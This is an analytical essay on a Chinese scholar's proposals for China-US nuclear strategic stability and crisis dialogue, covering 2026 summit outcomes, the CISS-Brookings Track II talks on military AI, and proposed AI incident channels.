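A country has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. When two countries both have one, neither can escape retaliation by disarming the other, a condition called *mutual vulnerability*. This should lead to what Western specialists call *strategic stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) and neither needs to build more weapons in peacetime to keep its ability to retaliate (arms race stability).

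The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition with huge arsenals of roughly equal size, under what strategists call mutually assured destruction. Zhang (2024), in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen*, argues that China and the United States should reach it differently. China's arsenal is smaller, but it does not need to match the American one as long as China can reliably retaliate. Stability would rest on both governments acknowledging that each is vulnerable to the other.

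Zhang distinguishes nuclear arms control, which China would discuss, from disarmament, which it would join only after deep American and Russian cuts. If all three countries cut by the same percentage today, China, whose force is already smaller, might no longer be sure it could retaliate, while the other two would keep far more weapons than they needed. Zhang therefore thinks it was unreasonable for Trump to demand in 2019 that China join the American and Russian disarmament talks. Beijing instead offered a two-way dialogue on strategic security, but Zhang says Washington did not respond positively.

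He wants scholars and former officials to work out the agenda before the governments meet in a 2+2 format. The agenda would include missile defences, long-range conventional weapons, space, cybersecurity and military AI, because some of these could threaten China's ability to retaliate even if the number of American warheads stayed the same.

Washington has been reluctant to acknowledge nuclear vulnerability publicly, as Zhang asks. If it did, American allies might doubt that the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend them, and Beijing might feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan or its neighbours. Zhao (2024) takes this worry seriously in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, and recommends that Beijing reassure the region about conventional attack to weaken resistance to a more stable nuclear relationship. Zhang's offer of a pledge on neighbours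 is a step in that direction, but it does not meet the main concern as long as it leaves out Taiwan.

China's nuclear buildup is a greater difficulty for Zhang. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that new American weapons are the main reason for it. American missile defences have improved gradually, and China did not rush to expand when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Yet it recently began building three large fields of missile silos at once. Silos are a poor answer to missile defence, and China could have relied more on manoeuvrable missiles or better decoys. Many Chinese nuclear specialists apparently did not expect the expansion, and some still do not understand its military purpose.

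Zhao attributes the buildup mainly to politics. Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status, and Zhao thinks Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China's rise and treat it with respect. If Zhao is right, an American statement about mutual vulnerability might not slow the buildup much, because Xi wants more than a secure ability to retaliate.

Zhao infers Xi's motives largely from speeches, military writings and private conversations, so his case is not conclusive. He also allows that silos may help China survive a disarming first strike, which a country worried about its second-strike capability would want. Xi may well have both military and political motives. Whatever his motives, Zhang's argument depends on China's force remaining much smaller than the American one, and neither his 2024 article nor his 2025 programme mentions the silos.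 It will become harder to explain why China should stay out of disarmament talks as it builds more.

Another problem is that "strategic stability" means different things to different people. In 2013 Zhang noted that he used it specifically for the nuclear relationship. Zhao writes that China's political leaders have never accepted the Western definition. They use the phrase for the health of the whole relationship, which to them means above all that Washington accepts their political system and respects China's "core interests". American officials could therefore agree to talks on strategic stability without realizing that their Chinese counterparts expected to discuss Taiwan.

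### What had happened by late 2026?

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, as Zhang had hoped, and the two governments endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things, with Washington presenting a set of practical deals and Beijing a doctrine. According to Asia Times (2026), Xi described the formula as guidance for relations over the next three years and beyond. That use of "strategic stability" is much closer to the leaders' broad meaning than to Zhang's nuclear one.

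The visit itself matches his programme most clearly, and the White House announced that Xi would make a return visit in the autumn. Its other results were limited. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals, and CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) found few specific public commitments.

Xi asked for better use of diplomatic and military channels. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* notes that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had also stressed the need for stronger military communication.

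The military talks that followed were regular but involved fairly junior officials. On 2 and 3 November, a principal director from the US defence department and a PLA senior colonel led the fourth session of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. This is close to Zhang's request for faster hotlines, but they agreed only that practical measures were important.

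When asked on 13 November about reports that Hegseth might soon visit China, a Chinese defence spokesperson said that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026).

The annual consultations on safety at sea took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed how they had applied the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the agenda for a 2027 working group meeting. The talks continued, as Zhang had asked, but neither November meeting was one of the four dialogues he wanted to revive or create, and the rules the two sides reviewed date from 2014 and 2015.

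The two governments have made some progress on his earlier request that their leaders adopt common principles for crises. According to Swaine's manual, American and Chinese defence officials have discussed many of the guidelines in the crisis communication working group, but they had not reached a final agreement by August 2026.

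## What has he said about military AI?

Zhang has written very little about artificial intelligence (AI). He mentions it in at least four articles from 2020 to 2024, usually as one item in a list. None of the summaries of his ten articles on China-US Focus mentions it.

In the 2020 article that CSIS translated, he discusses Taiwan and the South China Sea, then lists other possible dangers, such as a collapse of nuclear talks with North Korea or an incident in space. One of these is an arms race between China and the United States in non-nuclear strategic weapons, AI weapons and hypersonic weapons. He does not explain in the article how AI weapons might lead to a crisis.

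His fullest statement is two short paragraphs in *New Rules for Changing Times* (Zhang, 2023). He lists six fields of security that need new or better international rules, including cybersecurity, space and AI. Without such rules, he writes, the use of AI, "especially its weaponization", adds to the risks to international security. He notes that the European Parliament had not yet approved the EU's AI Act, and that an agreement on AI signed that January covered only the United States and the EU. He thinks the world urgently needs an agreement that includes every country.

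He does not say what that agreement should forbid. He is more specific about cybersecurity, where he wants a ban on attacks on internet infrastructure, and space, where he points to the draft treaty against weapons in orbit that China and Russia have promoted since 2008. His two examples give little guidance on military AI, because the EU's law exempts military systems and the transatlantic agreement dealt with civilian uses such as weather forecasting and health care.

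In January 2024, Zhang included the "weaponization of artificial intelligence" on the agenda for his proposed nuclear dialogue, along with cybersecurity, space and missile defence. He cited changes in science and technology but did not explain how AI related to nuclear stability. That May, in *China's Strategic Choices in a Changing World* (Zhang, 2024), he mentioned "ethical concerns" about AI weapons in a sentence that also covered cyberwarfare and the digital divide. He blamed such problems on laws and institutions that had failed to keep up with technology.

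Zhang does not mention AI in his December 2025 programme. He lists cybersecurity, space and nuclear fail-safes as related topics for talks on strategic stability, but leaves out AI, missile defence and long-range conventional weapons, which he had included in 2024. He introduces the shorter list with "such as", so he may not have meant to drop anything. But he does not mention AI in his proposals for regional security in *Asia-Pacific Options and Prospects* (Zhang, 2025) either. He apparently regards military AI as a real but secondary danger, and he has not published a worked-out view of it.

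### The dialogue between CISS and Brookings

Other people at CISS have done far more on the subject. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side for the first three rounds. John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American side. Zheng wrote in *China-US relations*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, that the two sides discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, how international law applies to these weapons, and how humans should supervise them.

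Fu told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the weaponization of AI inevitable, so countries had to find a way to govern it. She wanted an inclusive international committee to work out norms. Zhang later made a similar call for an agreement among all countries, but this is also close to Beijing's official line, so it is weak evidence that Fu and Zhang influenced each other in either direction.

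The two teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments become confident enough to discuss the subject themselves. By early 2024 they agreed that AI weapons should respect the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These understandings did not bind either government.

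Much of the work has been on vocabulary. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams began with six terms, among them "lethality", "unmanned systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". They set the official American and Chinese definitions side by side so that each team could see what the other meant, but did not try to negotiate shared definitions. This aim is modest but sensible, given how much trouble the two governments have had with the term "strategic stability".

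By June 2026 the dialogue had reached 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to a collection of CISS project essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. Its members can try out ideas that governments remain free to disown. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress has been uneven and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

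It is hard to tell how much the dialogue has influenced policy. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle the experts had already accepted. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the CISS collection, credits unofficial talks with "tangible policy impacts", but does not trace any particular decision to them. Both governments also had other obvious reasons to want the 2024 agreement.

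No known source shows that Zhang took part in the dialogue. He is not one of the five people who wrote the CISS collection, or one of the four dialogue members who wrote a joint paper for Brookings. Neither publication gives a full list of participants, so he could have attended a session without being named. He sits on CISS's academic committee, but the centre runs many projects, so his seat does not show whether he took part in this one.

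Zhang and Fu Ying also have no known joint work, though both are connected with the same centre. China-US Focus said Fu led a group of Chinese scholars to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but did not name them. Grandview is not known to have held a dialogue on military AI. Its talks with Inter Mediate, which Zhang joined, were about strategic security more generally.

### Would his methods work with AI?

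Zhang has not applied his ideas about crisis management to AI, but members of the CISS and Brookings dialogue recommend many of the same tools: hotlines, advance notice and rules for encounters. They also give reasons to think that some of these will work less well when the forces involved depend on AI.

In the joint paper *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system dangerously. The system then acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. For example, a drone might misread a signal and fire on a ship, and the ship's navy might fire back. If that navy also relies on AI, its response creates another chance of failure, and the crisis can escalate.

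Sisson wants the two countries to agree on which failures and uses to tackle first. The usual method, multiplying the probability of each event by the harm it would do, requires probabilities that nobody has an accepted way to estimate. She suggests instead counting the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system, or starting with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers to begin with mature systems while watching the newer ones, since an immature technology can suddenly come into use.

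Speed is the most obvious difficulty for a hotline. Qi warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions until fighting moves too fast for human commanders to control. In 2001, American officials waited days for useful contact with Beijing, and a delay that long would make a hotline useless once automated systems on both sides were firing.

It could still help after a single failure, before anyone retaliates. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that a false warning or an unintended cyber operation could look like a deliberate attack, especially to a government that already expects one. Qi therefore proposes a narrow channel for establishing whether a dangerous anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", leaving the question of blame for later. Each side would report when the problem occurred, the sector affected,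 its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of forgery, and its efforts to contain the damage.

This partly answers Swaine's point that Chinese leaders will not talk until they have agreed on a position, because engineers could report a fault without settling what their country wanted from the crisis. But reporting a fault often means admitting responsibility, so leaders might insist on approving the message first. A government could also claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction. If the malfunction were real, the government might be unable to explain it, because even a model's developers cannot always tell why it acted as it did. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling failures from attacks, but neither military is likely to show the other enough of its systems to convince it.

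Forged messages and videos are a related problem. Dong Ting of CISS recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the following year and first used it formally during the 1967 war in the Middle East. Dong would like China and the United States to use their own crisis channels similarly, to gain a few hours to check AI-generated content before either government responds politically. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, adds that the two countries must protect the channel itself. He suggests that they agree on ways to verify text and voices, and that each promise never to use AI to imitate the other's official communications.

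Advance notice is harder to adapt to AI. Zhang wants notice of missile launches, which the other side can detect. But AI is software, and Kahl explains that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites use it. Many of the same programs will also run on civilian networks. Inspections thorough enough to check compliance might expose military secrets, so verifiable limits would be hard to agree on.

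Kahl instead proposes steps that need less verification, such as notice of exercises with drone swarms and an exchange of the principles each military uses to test its systems. Such notice would fit easily into the memorandum on major military activities that Zhang wants to improve. Kahl also suggests a pledge to require human approval for any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when fighters intercept a reconnaissance aircraft. The pledge could be added to the existing rules for encounters, but it would cover only firing and would not have prevented the collision of 2001. Neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it. Sun warns that in many systems supposedly under human control, the human does little more than give formal approval.

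The same doubt applies to nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and would look for specific uses that both countries could rule out. Qi argues that human control of the launch button is not enough, because AI can be used at many earlier points in the process, for instance to sort the intelligence that leaders see. If an official makes the final decision based on a faulty warning, that still counts as human control in the sense that Biden and Xi agreed on.

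Qi also makes an argument that Zhang's 2024 article leaves out. AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then be more likely to use its weapons early in a crisis, for fear of losing them. If China's missiles became easier to find, an American statement accepting mutual vulnerability would reassure Beijing less, and Beijing would have another reason to build more missiles. Military AI therefore seems more important to Zhang's idea of strategic stability than the space he gives it suggests.

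### The official talks of 2026

The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls it "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

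In early September, Xiao complained that Beijing had still not published a clear agenda, which left Washington to propose many of the topics. She suggested starting with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel. She also warned that governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but people in companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI. A hotline between officials would therefore need technical experts available.

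The first session took place that month as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made his return visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The channel resembles what Xiao and Qi had proposed, and it extends the hotlines Zhang favours to a field where he had not asked for one.

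The two governments' announcements use different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, which would exclude almost every military system now in service. The governments probably mean the same thing. However, the quoted passages do not define an "incident", and the channel will be of little use if officials disagree about when to use it.

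On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had announced the start of the dialogue. His role and the September session at the trade talks suggest that economic officials are leading it, whereas Zhang wanted the foreign and defence ministries to discuss AI weapons together. If economic officials also run the incident channel, it may suit a cyberattack on a bank or a power grid, but communication about a military drone that fired by mistake would probably still go through the defence hotlines.
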